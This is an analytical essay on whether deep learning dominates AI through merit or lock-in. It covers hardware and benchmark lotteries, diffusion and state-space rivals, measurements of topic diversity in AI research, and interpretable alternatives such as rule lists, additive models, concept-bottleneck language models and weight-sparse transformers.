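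Sutton's lesson does more to explain why hand-built knowledge lost than why deep learning won. The chess program of 1997 used search and hardly any learning, and the n-gram translators were a general method that used a great deal of computing. Explaining why deep learning beat other general methods requires knowing how each of them scales. In their standard form, kernel methods compare every training example with every other, so a million examples require a table of a trillion entries, and doubling the data quadruples the table. Researchers have found approximations that need less computing, but deep learning doesn't need such a table at all, and the computing required to train it grows only in proportion to the number of examples.

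### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) makes the best-known argument that merit only partly explains deep learning's dominance. A research idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Hooker's main example is deep learning, which lacked suitable hardware and software for about three decades before it won.

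According to Sara Hooker's "The Hardware Lottery," researchers invented backpropagation in 1963 and reinvented it in 1976 and 1988. By 1989 they had combined it with the layered networks that later transformed computer vision. But the ordinary processors of the time handled instructions largely one after another and fetched data through a single channel to memory. Networks with many layers rely on matrix multiplication, which needs many simple calculations done at once, so they overwhelmed these machines.

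Symbolic AI suited the AI tools of the time much better than neural networks did. Its rules were easy to write in LISP and Prolog, the programming languages most AI students had to learn, while neural networks were awkward to write in either. Several of the special-purpose computers of the 1980s and early 1990s, including the Connection Machine and those of Japan's "fifth generation" project, also favoured logic programming in these languages. Hooker thinks this fit partly explains why symbolic AI stayed popular for so long.

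Neural networks became practical because of hardware made for video games. Manufacturers had developed graphics processing units (GPUs) to draw images, which, like training neural networks, requires many simple calculations at once. In the 2000s, researchers began training networks on GPUs. Hooker compares a 2012 Google experiment, which used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to learn to recognise cats, with one a year later that did the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

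This was probably less of a fluke than she says. Saphra and colleagues point out that chipmakers turned to parallel designs because shrinking transistors no longer saved as much power as it once had. The industry therefore had a strong reason to build chips that do many things at once, even without video games. The earlier cases of direct current and railways suggest a similar reading, in which GPUs were the new component and gamers were the niche that paid for its development.

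Hooker's larger worry is that specialised chips now make it more expensive to leave the mainstream. Designing a new chip takes two to three years and costs $30–80 million, and the chip is profitable only if customers keep using it for more than about three years, so chipmakers design for models that already sell. Her example of a design that suffered is the capsule network, a computer vision model meant to represent how the parts of an object fit together. In 2019 two Google researchers, Paul Barham and Michael Isard, found that capsule networks ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and on Google's own AI chips. Nobody knows whether they would have done better with suitable hardware, and Hooker says that such counterfactuals are hard to assess.

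### Software, habits and tests

Fishman and Hancox-Li describe similar pressures from software and skill. The standard tools for building AI, such as TensorFlow and PyTorch, are essentially software for running backpropagation. Researchers have also built up years of intuition about how to make neural networks work. Someone who tries to build a competitive image classifier from probabilistic models, for example, has to write more software, has less experience to draw on, and is less likely to impress colleagues with the result. They compare this to a choice between exploring new methods and exploiting familiar ones, in which each decision to exploit makes it easier to exploit again.

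The same pressure exists closer to the hardware. According to *Pushing Tensor Accelerators Beyond MatMul in a User-Schedulable Language* (2025), AI chips are so difficult to program that developers often rely on the manufacturer's ready-made versions of a few common operations. A method that needs a different operation may run slowly, even if the chip could in principle perform that operation quickly.

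Tests can also favour the leading design. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) examined SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks on which researchers compared models by average score. It re-ranked some 55 models using each of the 70 possible choices of four tasks, and six different models came first. It also found that seven of the eight tasks in an earlier set, GLUE, require a model to judge how two or more pieces of text relate, which suits the transformer's attention mechanism. Other equally sensible tasks might have encouraged different designs.

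The SuperGLUE models were all neural networks, mostly transformers, so this result is evidence about which neural network looks best. It provides little evidence on whether benchmarks have kept out approaches other than deep learning. Benchmarks can also help an outsider, since a clear win in a public contest is hard to ignore, as the Toronto group found in 2012.

Each of these pressures corresponds to a cause of increasing returns in the work of Arthur or David.

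| Source of advantage | How it grows with adoption | Cause of increasing returns |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | A $50 million design costs $5,000 a chip if 10,000 sell, and $50 if a million do | Economies of scale |
| Software | Chips, programming tools and models have to fit one another | Technical interrelatedness |
| Researchers' skills | Experience with neural networks is of little use for other methods | Investment that people cannot easily undo |
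| Shared settings and trained models | Newcomers copy what earlier researchers learned | Experience through use |
| Benchmarks | Reviewers expect results on the usual tests, which suit the usual designs | Technical interrelatedness, with the test as the standard |

The table makes lock-in plausible, but the two cotton-spinning machines showed that increasing returns do not guarantee it. LISP, Prolog and the n-gram translators lost even though they too had software, trained specialists and standard tests.

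### How the rivals stand in 2026

Most current competition is within deep learning. Standard language models generate one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, from left to right. A diffusion language model instead starts with a blank or scrambled passage and fills it in over several rounds, working on many tokens at once. In *Beyond Moore's Law*, Yazdanbakhsh (2025) of Google DeepMind warned that chips designed around transformers might lead the field to neglect this approach.

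Lock-in has not kept diffusion language models from being built so far. In *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model*, Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues (2026) list releases from Google, the chipmaker NVIDIA and the start-up Inception, which Kuleshov co-founded. Some of these models produce thousands of tokens a second on standard GPUs. They argue that writing one token at a time, as the leading design does, leaves much of a GPU idle, so in this respect existing hardware suits diffusion models better. Google and NVIDIA converted existing language models into diffusion models, which let the new design reuse much of the training already put into the leading one. Arthur's model leaves out this kind of help.

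Diffusion models are still at a disadvantage in training. A much-quoted estimate held that they need about 16 times as much computing as standard models to predict text equally well. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, trained about 1,700 models to check this estimate.

| How they measured or built the diffusion model | Computing needed, relative to a standard model |
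|---|---|
| Older scoring method | 17.8 times |
| Same models, scored in the order they actually fill in words | 12.8 times |
| Redesigned, writing in blocks of 32 tokens | 7.8 times |
| Redesigned, blocks of 8 tokens | 4.6 times |
| Redesigned, blocks of 4 tokens | 3.0 times |

The first improvement came entirely from the change of test, so an unsuitable test accounted for more than a quarter of the apparent gap. Better design accounts for the rest of the improvement. But a block of one token would be a standard model, so the small blocks in the last rows give up some of the parallel writing that makes diffusion attractive. A gap remained at every block size, though it looks larger in computing than in quality because language models improve slowly as computing grows. By the study's formulas, a model that needs three times as much computing to match another has a prediction error only about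 7% higher when both get the same amount.

State-space models are another challenger. A transformer's attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. A state-space model keeps a running summary of fixed size, so its work grows only in proportion to the length. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) describes Qwen3-Next, a large Alibaba model that alternates layers of this general kind with ordinary attention. It also reports that a small state-space model, Mamba-3 with 1.5 billion weights, beat its closest competitor among the less compute-intensive alternatives to attention by about 1.8 points on average. Mamba-3's designers changed the mathematics partly to keep GPUs busier. Rivals like these survive by adapting to the hardware and combining with the transformer, so the designs have merged more than they have replaced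 one another.

Hardware companies are specialising further. *Vision-centric generative AI models* (2026) describes Google's TPU v4 chip of 2021 as part of a system for training ever larger transformers, and in 2024 the American start-up Etched announced a chip that runs only transformers. Intel's Loihi chip instead supports "spiking" networks, whose units, like brain cells, respond only when their inputs change, which saves energy. Fishman and Hancox-Li note that researchers have proposed such networks since the 1990s, and that few adopted them in large part because standard hardware supported them poorly.

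The older approaches to AI are still used, mostly as specialised tools or as parts of larger systems. Programs that combine many small decision trees are still common for tables of business data. The Go program AlphaGo paired neural networks with an explicit search through possible moves, a technique much older than deep learning. But none of the older approaches seems close to competing as a general language system, and apparently no one has done a study like that of Wang and colleagues in which one of them gets computing power and tuning comparable to a neural network's.

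### Telling merit from lock-in

A fair comparison would give a neglected method the same computing power and tuning as the favourite. When researchers have done this within deep learning, the favourite's lead has usually shrunk. Fishman and Hancox-Li cite an older kind of vision network that became competitive with transformers on large image collections once researchers added engineering improvements from the transformer era. They also cite a decade of work on teaching computers to judge similarity, in which most of the apparent progress disappeared after researchers accounted for the newer methods' larger computing budgets.

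If deep learning won on merit, the performance gap between it and a well-tuned alternative should persist or widen as both get more computing power. If it won through lock-in, the gap should shrink as people gain experience with the alternative. The diffusion results fit a mixture of the two. The gap fell by more than half as researchers improved the measurement and the design, but it held steady when Wang and colleagues tried a computing budget three times larger than any they had used to fit their formulas.

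A method's merit is also hard to separate from the hardware, because a method can scale only on machines that suit it. The chess program in Sutton's example ran on special chips built for search. *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs* (2025) argues that the most popular algorithms rely on matrix multiplication because GPUs are good at it, and that this match let them scale. If a different kind of computer had been cheap, another method might have improved most with extra computing. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) reasonably concludes that hardware influenced which ideas became cheap and convenient enough to dominate, but that this doesn't make the transformer scientifically empty or prove its rivals better.

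The evidence that deep learning won on merit is strongest for its contest with systems built on hand-written knowledge, which lost in one field after another, including translation, where Google tried them at full scale. Lock-in better explains why the transformer has displaced its close relatives so thoroughly. It is still unclear whether deep learning beat kernel methods and probabilistic models on merit or through lock-in, but those methods had large research communities and a head start in the 2000s, so they did not lack support early on.

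Testing an alternative to deep learning properly would be expensive. Wang and colleagues used about 136,000 GPU-hours, which would cost around $540,000 at an assumed $4 an hour, even with existing software and chips. A method that doesn't consist of matrix multiplication would need new software and perhaps a new chip, which Hooker estimates would cost $30–80 million. A cheap trial on existing equipment could give the wrong answer. Neural networks would have failed such a trial in 1995 because the hardware wasn't ready, even though most of the ideas behind them were in place.

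## Whether AI research has become less diverse

A fair trial of a neglected method takes money, chips and people who still know how to make the method work. If deep learning has drawn nearly everyone away from its rivals, such trials will get harder every year, much as Fogbank became harder to remake once its makers had retired. Several groups of researchers have tried to measure how far this shift has gone by studying the topics of AI papers.

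### Topics, shares and distances

Studies of diversity in AI research usually start with a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to appear in the same abstracts. One group might include "patient" and "clinical", and another "proof" and "theorem". The program represents each paper as a mixture of these topics, and adding up the mixtures for a year's papers gives each topic's share of the field that year.

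Diversity then has three parts. Variety is the number of topics, balance is how evenly the papers spread across them, and disparity is how different the topics are from one another. A common measure of balance is entropy,

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …),

where each p is one topic's share. If three topics have 50%, 25% and 25% of the papers, the entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits. If the shares are 80%, 10% and 10%, it falls to 0.92, because anyone who guesses that a random paper is about the biggest topic will usually be right.

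Entropy doesn't account for disparity. The Rao–Stirling index does, by multiplying the two shares in every pair of topics by the distance between the topics and adding up the results. Two topics are far apart if they rarely appear in the same paper. Suppose that image recognition and translation are 0.2 apart because both now rely on neural networks, while automated theorem proving is 0.9 from each of them.

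| Image recognition | Translation | Theorem proving | Entropy | Rao–Stirling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 1.50 | 0.19 |
| 25% | 25% | 50% | 1.50 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.92 | 0.10 |

The top two rows have the same entropy, but the second is more diverse on the Rao–Stirling index because its largest topic is the one least like the others. Martin Weitzman's measure, devised for ecosystems, adds up the distances between topics and ignores their shares, so it gives all three rows the same score. It reflects which ideas are still present more than how many people pursue them.

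### AI preprints up to 2020

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, applied all three kinds of measure to the 1.84 million papers posted up to August 2020 on arXiv, a repository where researchers share papers before peer review. They counted as AI research all papers in four categories devoted to AI and machine learning, just under 89,000 in total, plus papers from other fields that used the characteristic terms of those categories unusually often. Their topic model found 750 topics, of which they discarded 193 as too generic or too hard to interpret.

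They calculated each measure in three ways. Balance and the Rao–Stirling index rose strongly after 2012 and stagnated from 2017. Weitzman's measure grew and levelled off earlier. The pattern was similar when they changed how they identified AI papers, used a different topic model, or sampled 1,000 papers from each year so that the recent boom would not dominate. In some of these checks, diversity had begun to fall.

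The title is therefore a little stronger than the result. In the main analysis, AI research on arXiv was more diverse in 2020 than in 2012, but its diversity had stopped growing. The size of these changes is also hard to judge, because Klinger and colleagues rescaled each series to make the measures comparable.

### Companies and their influence

Companies accounted for about 10% of institutions' appearances on AI papers, ten times their share elsewhere on arXiv. The 15 most active companies contributed to about a quarter of AI papers between 2015 and 2019, but to almost a fifth in early 2020. Their share fell because everyone else's output grew faster.

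Klinger and colleagues repeatedly sampled 1,000 papers with a company author and 1,000 without, all from after 2015. The company papers were less diverse on every version of every measure. They focused more on language, images, recommendation systems, advertising and the efficient use of GPUs, and less on symbolic techniques and statistical methods outside deep learning. Academic papers more often dealt with health, law and ethics.

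The evidence is weaker for individual organisations. Klinger and colleagues compared 188 organisations over 2018–2020, allowing for how much each had published. Companies were narrower on two measures, balance and the Rao–Stirling index, but only three of the twelve estimates were more than twice their standard error. The narrowest organisations included MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley as well as Google and Microsoft, although the ranking is very uncertain.

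Companies could also narrow the field by influencing other researchers. Papers with a company author received 26.5 citations on average, compared with 13.6 for other papers. Company papers still received roughly twice as many after Klinger and colleagues controlled for year, topics and number of institutions. Universities co-authored 60% of company papers. The ten universities that worked with companies most averaged 23.4 citations per AI paper, compared with 10.3 for those ranked below 500th.

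This is consistent with companies steering the field, but it is not good evidence that they do. Strong universities may attract company partners because they already work on the popular topics. Klinger and colleagues say they assumed that companies influence the field and did not test it. They suggest following researchers who move from universities into industry to see whether their topics change.

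Paper counts probably understate companies' influence on AI research, because training a leading model takes computing power that few universities can afford and may produce only one paper or none. Klinger and colleagues cite work by Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed suggesting that deep learning has opened a "compute divide" separating companies and their elite university partners from smaller institutions. If so, the institutions that seem to have kept the most diverse research interests are also the least able to test an alternative to deep learning at scale.

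### Peer-reviewed papers and the years since 2020

Preprints leave out a good deal of AI research, particularly from earlier decades. In *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026) sorted 494,311 papers from 41 conferences and 139 journals into 150 topics, covering 1990 to 2021. They measured inequality between the topics with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all topics are the same size and close to 1 when one topic has nearly all the papers. Inequality fell until about 2012 and then rose.

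Zhou and colleagues see this as consistent with a narrowing of AI research, but the two studies' results differ for 2012 to 2017, when balance on arXiv was still improving. This may be because arXiv held only a small and unusual part of AI research in 2012. As people from more branches of the field began to post there, it would have become more diverse even if the field did not. In that case the peer-reviewed record is the better guide, and the narrowing began with deep learning's first big successes.

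Two studies extend the record to 2025, but they cover all of computer science. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, took the ten most distinctive keywords from the abstracts of 7.2 million papers published since 1990. The Gini coefficient of these keywords stayed near 0.26 until 2017, when the transformer was introduced, and then rose to 0.33.

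Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, drew random pairs of papers from each year's arXiv output and measured how much their vocabularies overlapped. Computer science papers became more alike at a nearly constant rate from 2015 to 2025, while mathematics and physics papers hardly changed. Language models do not seem to have started or sped up this trend, which was slightly slower after 2022.

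Part of the trend in both studies comes from AI's growth within computer science. By Lu and colleagues' count, AI's share of the papers rose from 40% to over 55% between 2017 and 2025. A discipline becomes less balanced when one large subject grows, even if that subject stays as varied as before. Changes in format can also make research look less diverse. Bekkerman and colleagues at first found a sharp drop in diversity in biomedical papers, but most of it disappeared once they removed 105 stock phrases about licences, data and authors' roles. They show a corrected series only for the biomedical fields, although the layouts of computer science papers were also becoming more standard. Some of the convergence in computer science may therefore be in how people write papers.

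### Methods instead of topics

None of these measures directly tracks whether researchers are abandoning rival methods. Transformers that translate text, label photographs and predict the shapes of proteins belong to three topics but use one method. Klinger and colleagues connect the rise in diversity after 2012 to the spread of deep learning into new settings. A topic model can therefore show growing diversity while researchers use fewer methods.

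*Citations Are Late* (Ustyuzhanin, Trofimova and Zuenko, 2026) measured more directly which methods researchers used. It used a language model to read the abstracts of language-processing papers from 2013 to 2022 and record which kind of model each paper used. The share using recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and carry a memory forward, fell from 43% in 2016 to 7% in 2022, while the share using transformers rose from 0% to 47%. Two people labelled about 100 abstracts by hand according to whether the method relied on recurrence, and the language model matched their agreed labels for 88% of the papers relevant to that question.

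These figures show one leading method replacing another more than a narrowing of the field. The most popular kind of model had a little under half of the papers in both 2016 and 2022, but the field dropped its leading method within those six years, so it was not locked in to it. However, recurrent networks and transformers are both neural networks, so a count that only separated neural networks from everything else would not show this change. The level of detail matters here for the same reason it did with dominant designs.

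Their data also stop before ChatGPT had much effect on research. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) covers later years, using 80,814 papers from five leading AI conferences. "Language model" was among the keywords of fewer than 340 of the 8,733 papers accepted in 2022 (under 4%) and 3,720 of the 19,800 accepted in 2025 (19%). The keywords came largely from titles and authors' own lists, so these counts probably miss many papers that use a language model without being about one.

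*The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) reports that established language researchers moved towards general machine-learning conferences after the rise of large language models. The share of their papers at those conferences rose by 8.6 percentage points, and the share at specialist language conferences fell by about as much. Khanbayov and Kurban cover only one of the three main specialist conferences, so part of the increase they found may come from papers that would previously have appeared at the other two.

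### Is the concentration reasonable?

Researchers have good reasons to move to a method that works, and sharing a method also benefits the field. Fishman and Hancox-Li report that specialists in computer vision now feel able to read papers about language, which once required training in linguistics. But they doubt that unity is a virtue in AI for the same reasons as in physics. Physicists expect a common theory because all matter consists of the same few kinds of particle, whereas AI researchers adopted the transformer because it performed well.

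Klinger and colleagues accept that some of the lost diversity may not have been worth keeping, since people may stick with an old method out of habit or because they lack the skills or equipment for a better one. Lu and colleagues also accept that concentrating on a successful approach can be efficient.

The case against concentration is that sensible individual choices can leave everyone worse off. Klinger and colleagues describe a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu in which researchers choose between improving the dominant technology and keeping a second-best alternative alive. They have strong incentives to improve the dominant one, even though society would be better off if some of them worked on the alternative. Like the first buyers of design B in Arthur's example, whoever maintains the alternative makes a sacrifice now, and the benefit goes to anyone who needs it later.

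Lu and colleagues go further and argue that each breakthrough uses up the variety of ideas that people would have built the next one from. They count a noun as an idea if it appears in at least ten papers a year for two consecutive years. The number of these nouns rose after the 2012 vision network from Toronto and again after the transformer. Both times it later fell below the level their model predicted, and the drop was steeper after the transformer. This is thin evidence for such a strong claim. Nouns can also go out of use because people rename things, even if they are still working on the same ideas. There have been only a few breakthroughs to compare, and Lu and colleagues say that too few years have passed since 2022 for a definite conclusion.

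Concentration could also hurt alternatives through peer review. In Lu and colleagues' data on 73,089 reviews from 2017 to 2025, reviewers' confidence in their own judgements fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a five-point scale. They suspect this is because it has become harder to match papers with reviewers who know the subject. Papers on unfamiliar methods would presumably suffer most, since they need reviewers who understand those methods.

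Overall, the evidence fits the view that most researchers are responding reasonably to success. But the alternatives may still have too little support, because nobody in this system is responsible for keeping them going. Governments could take this on, but Klinger and colleagues expect officials to be drawn to the same promising methods as researchers. Officials also find unusual work hard to judge, and most public research budgets are small compared with those of the large technology companies.

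### A smaller share of a larger field

A method can lose most of its share of a field and still gain researchers. Suppose 200 of a field's 1,000 researchers work on a method. If the field grows to 10,000 and the method's share falls from 20% to 5%, 500 people work on it. Every measure of balance would show a loss of diversity, even though more people know how to use the method than before.

AI has grown about this fast. At the five conferences Khanbayov and Kurban studied, accepted papers rose from 2,445 in 2017 to 19,800 in 2025. The table uses their counts for 2023 and 2025.

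| Papers at five AI conferences | 2023 | 2025 | Change in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With "language model" as a keyword | 944 | 3,720 | 7.8% to 18.8% |
| All others | 11,177 | 16,080 | 92.2% to 81.2% |
| State-space models | 3 | 42 | 0.02% to 0.2% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 13 | 100 | 0.1% to 0.5% |

The number of papers on other subjects grew by 44%, even though their share fell by 11 percentage points. State-space models, an alternative to the transformer that processes text by keeping a running summary, had almost no share in either year, but the number of papers on them rose from three to 42. Mechanistic interpretability, the effort to work out what the parts of a trained network do, also grew quickly, but it is a way of studying deep learning and does not compete with it.

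Khanbayov and Kurban report that the number of papers on several traditional language tasks, such as working out which sense of a word a writer intended, has levelled off or declined at the main language conference. But people may have stopped writing about these tasks because language models now do them well enough, in which case nobody has lost the capability.

It is harder to find out how many people work on rivals to deep learning. Lu and colleagues found that 54% of 918,862 recorded moves by researchers between branches of computer science ended in AI. But they divide the field only into AI, computer systems and theory, so a researcher who leaves symbolic reasoning for neural networks is not counted as moving. Zhou and colleagues found that older approaches such as fuzzy logic and expert systems appear more in journals, which the conference studies leave out. None of these studies counts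 the people working on a particular rival method from year to year.

The number of people working on a method matters most for its survival. In Henrich's model of skills in small societies, the risk of losing a craft depends on how many people are learning it, not on their share of the population. Klinger and colleagues similarly suggest looking for a minimum level of activity below which a research topic cannot sustain itself, but nobody has estimated one for AI. Even above that level, a falling share does some harm. If a method keeps the same number of researchers while its rival's number multiplies, it will fall further behind and look worse to students and funders every year.

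In Zhou and colleagues' data, multilayer perceptrons, the forerunners of today's deep networks, were the most common topic in AI conferences and journals in the early 1990s, and their share then declined gradually. Neural networks therefore entered their leanest years with a large literature and many trained people. This makes them a less reassuring example of an approach surviving decades of neglect than people often suggest. Symbolic and probabilistic methods probably have a similar reserve of papers and researchers today, but a method that only a few dozen people have ever tried does not.

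## Inherently interpretable models against deep learning

An inherently interpretable model is built so that people can follow how it reaches its outputs. AI's focus on deep learning could hold back the development of such models, since few students now learn to build them. But lock-in can prevent a capability only if the losing design could have provided it, and how well interpretable models compete with deep learning depends heavily on the kind of data.

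### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

A black box is a model that nobody can follow, either because it is too complicated or because its owner keeps it secret. To explain a black box's answers, people often build a second, simpler model that imitates it. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that people should stop doing this wherever a mistake could seriously hurt someone. She points out that a perfect imitation would make the original unnecessary, so any imitation worth building must differ from the original somewhere. If the two agree in 90% of cases, nobody knows whether they agree in the case at hand.

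An imitation can also match the original's answers by using different information. The news organisation ProPublica built an imitation of COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, and concluded that COMPAS was biased by race. But race is correlated with age and criminal record in the data, so ProPublica's model could have matched the scores even if COMPAS did not use race directly.

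Rudin's alternative for this task is short enough to print in full. A program called CORELS searched data from Broward County, Florida, for the best short list of rules and found this one:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three earlier offences, predict arrest.
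- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

These rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, which needs staff to type in more than 130 inputs by hand. If they get 1% of the inputs wrong, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error.

COMPAS is weak evidence about deep learning, because experts designed it by hand, and Rudin thinks people could follow it if its owner published it. Her example of a 2018 contest run by the credit-scoring company FICO is more relevant. FICO told entrants to build a black box and then explain it. One team submitted an interpretable model instead and won a prize, and Rudin reports no difference in accuracy between the two approaches. In her own work on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of one another. She gained much more by reading the models, finding faults in the data and correcting them.

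### Why a simple model may be among the good ones

Rudin's general argument starts from the statistician Leo Breiman's observation that many different models often fit the same data almost equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) defines the Rashomon set as all models whose error on the training data is below some threshold.

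Suppose analysts test several models on 1,000 past cases and the best gets 68% right. Luck alone can easily move such a score by a point or two, so the analysts have little reason to prefer that model to one that gets 67%. If thousands of models score about that well, at least one of them is probably simple.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, give conditions under which this reasoning becomes a proof. They treat every possible model as a point in a space where nearby points make similar predictions. If simple models are spread evenly enough through this space, any ball of a certain size contains at least one. A Rashomon set large enough to hold such a ball therefore contains a model that is both simple and accurate, and a set that holds four separate balls contains at least four such models. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the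 Occam Dilemma* (2025) adds that when outcomes depend partly on chance, analysts have to use simpler kinds of model, and more of those models perform about equally well.

Nobody can measure the Rashomon set of a large problem directly, but the set is probably large if decision trees, neural networks and plain regression all perform similarly on the data.

By the same rule, the argument gives much less hope for images and language, where neural networks beat other methods by wide margins, as in the 2012 photograph contest. There may still be many equally good neural networks, but the proof also requires simple models close to them, and a short rule about individual pixels is nowhere near a good photograph classifier. Rudin limits her main claim to "structured data with meaningful features", such as age or number of arrests. People have already chosen the useful quantities in such data, while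 a network that starts from pixels has to learn its own.

### Results on tables

Generalised additive models are the strongest interpretable competitors on tables. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) writes them as

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₃(x₃, x₄) + …,

where each x is one column of the table. A model of loan defaults might add one amount for the applicant's income, another for their age, and a third for the combination of debt and savings. Anyone can plot each function as a curve or a heat map and see what it contributes. Explainable boosting machines are a modern version that learns these functions from many small decision trees. An additive model cannot represent an effect that depends on five columns at once, so it should do worse where such effects matter.

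David Hand found that simple models often reached over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of datasets, in a study cited by *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020). *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that additive models remain competitive with neural networks on tables, especially small ones. It also reports that gradient-boosted trees, in which each new decision tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, generally beat deep networks on tables. But a boosted model can contain hundreds of trees, which makes it much harder to read than a single tree.

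Deep learning is catching up on tabular data. *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025) describes neural methods as highly competitive on such data and sometimes better on particular datasets. The best performers it discusses are transformers pretrained for tabular prediction, which at the time worked only on smaller datasets and were not truly interpretable.

In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 tables of real data. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, did best when the task was to predict a number. Methods that aim for the fewest possible rules or terms took significantly longer to train, which they call an "interpretability tax".

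People can see exactly how an interpretable model makes its predictions, but the world may not work the same way. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) found that equally accurate additive models can learn contradictory patterns from the same data, another case of the Rashomon effect. They also found that models using only a few columns can treat rare groups unfairly.

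Some of the pressures behind lock-in exist even for tabular data. Rudin complains that universities train researchers in deep learning and not in interpretable methods, that standard software supports interpretable methods poorly, and that companies that charge for each prediction would lose income if customers could use three printed rules instead. She suggests a law against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well, or at least a duty to report how well interpretable models perform. Such pressures may explain why people use interpretable models less than they could, but they have not stopped people from building them.

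### Building concepts into a network

Researchers have tried to build interpretable parts into neural networks for images and language. Rudin's colleagues built an image classifier that compares parts of a new photograph with typical parts of its training photographs. It might classify a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because the bird's head and throat resemble those of sparrows it was trained on. Rudin reports that these networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on, though harder to train because nobody had yet worked out the tricks that help with ordinary networks. But an ordinary deep network still computes how similar two throats are, so only the last stage of the reasoning can be inspected.

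A concept bottleneck is a related design, which researchers first used to classify images in 2020. It makes the network express its intermediate result in terms of concepts that people have named, and calculates the answer from those. The American start-up Guide Labs has scaled the idea furthest in language, with a model of 8 billion weights that it announced in Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026). The company's technical paper, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), describes how it works. For every word the model might write next, it calculates a score by adding up contributions from labelled concepts, from concepts it learned without labels, and from a remainder that nobody has interpreted:

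score = labelled concepts + unlabelled concepts + remainder.

If the word "goal" scores 5, for example, 3 points might come from the concept "football". Removing that concept would lower the score by exactly 3, because the score is a plain sum. This addresses Rudin's complaint about imitations, since the explanation is part of the calculation.

It explains less than the headline suggests. The paper does not claim that people can understand the entire model. By its measure, concepts accounted for about 85% of the output by the end of the main training run. Guide Labs kept the remainder because the model performed noticeably worse without it. The model also has three unlabelled concepts for every labelled one, and a label can be incomplete. In the paper's example, a concept labelled "sports" also carries information about gender.

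A forum post, *Steerling-8B: The First Inherently Interpretable Language Model*, objected that the labelled concepts might look meaningful without affecting the model's decisions. The sum largely rules this out for the final step, but nobody can read how the earlier layers determine which concepts to activate.

Guide Labs trained the model on 1.2 trillion tokens with 320 GPUs over about 21 days, or roughly 161,000 GPU-hours. That is about $640,000 at the $4 an hour assumed earlier for the diffusion experiments, though these older chips should cost less. After this run, the model scored 29.8% on MMLU, a four-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing would score 25%. The paper attributes this result to a training schedule that hid too much of the text from the model, and a short trial of further training raised the score to 41.6%. The company says the finished model performs within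 range of models trained on two to seven times as much data.

It is hard to say how much of the remaining gap is due to interpretability, because Guide Labs also chose a diffusion design that fills in blocks of 64 tokens. Wang and colleagues found that diffusion models with 32-token blocks needed 7.8 times as much computing as standard models. The diffusion design is partly tied to interpretability, since a model trained on text with missing words gives meaningful answers when people remove a word to see whether it mattered.

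An early test also showed that a concept visible inside the model could still be hard to control. Guide Labs tried to make the model write about 72 randomly chosen concepts by turning each one up inside the network. This brought out the concept slightly more strongly than asking for it in the prompt, but the writing was much worse, and about a third of the concepts never switched on. The paper attributes this to the fact that the model had not been trained with such changes, and the company added them to a later stage of training.

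### Transformers with most of their weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) took a different approach and simplified the whole network. In an ordinary transformer, each unit connects to thousands of others and takes part in many unrelated tasks. The researchers reset all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each unit had few connections to trace.

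They trained these models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tests, such as whether to close a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark. For each test, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping its performance. The remaining circuit was about 16 times smaller than the equivalent circuit in an ordinary transformer that predicted text equally well. The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One unit detects the opening quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and a later part of the network copies that record to the end of the text.

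Gao and colleagues' strongest result comes from a circuit that decides how many square brackets to close at the end of a list. The circuit averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. From this mechanism, they predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. When they then tested the complete network, it made this mistake, as did ordinary transformers of similar ability.

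Gao and colleagues closely studied three circuits, which they chose because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary ones of similar ability, both to train and to run. Keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights "remains a challenge". Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models ever to match the leading models, but they hope to reach about the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020.

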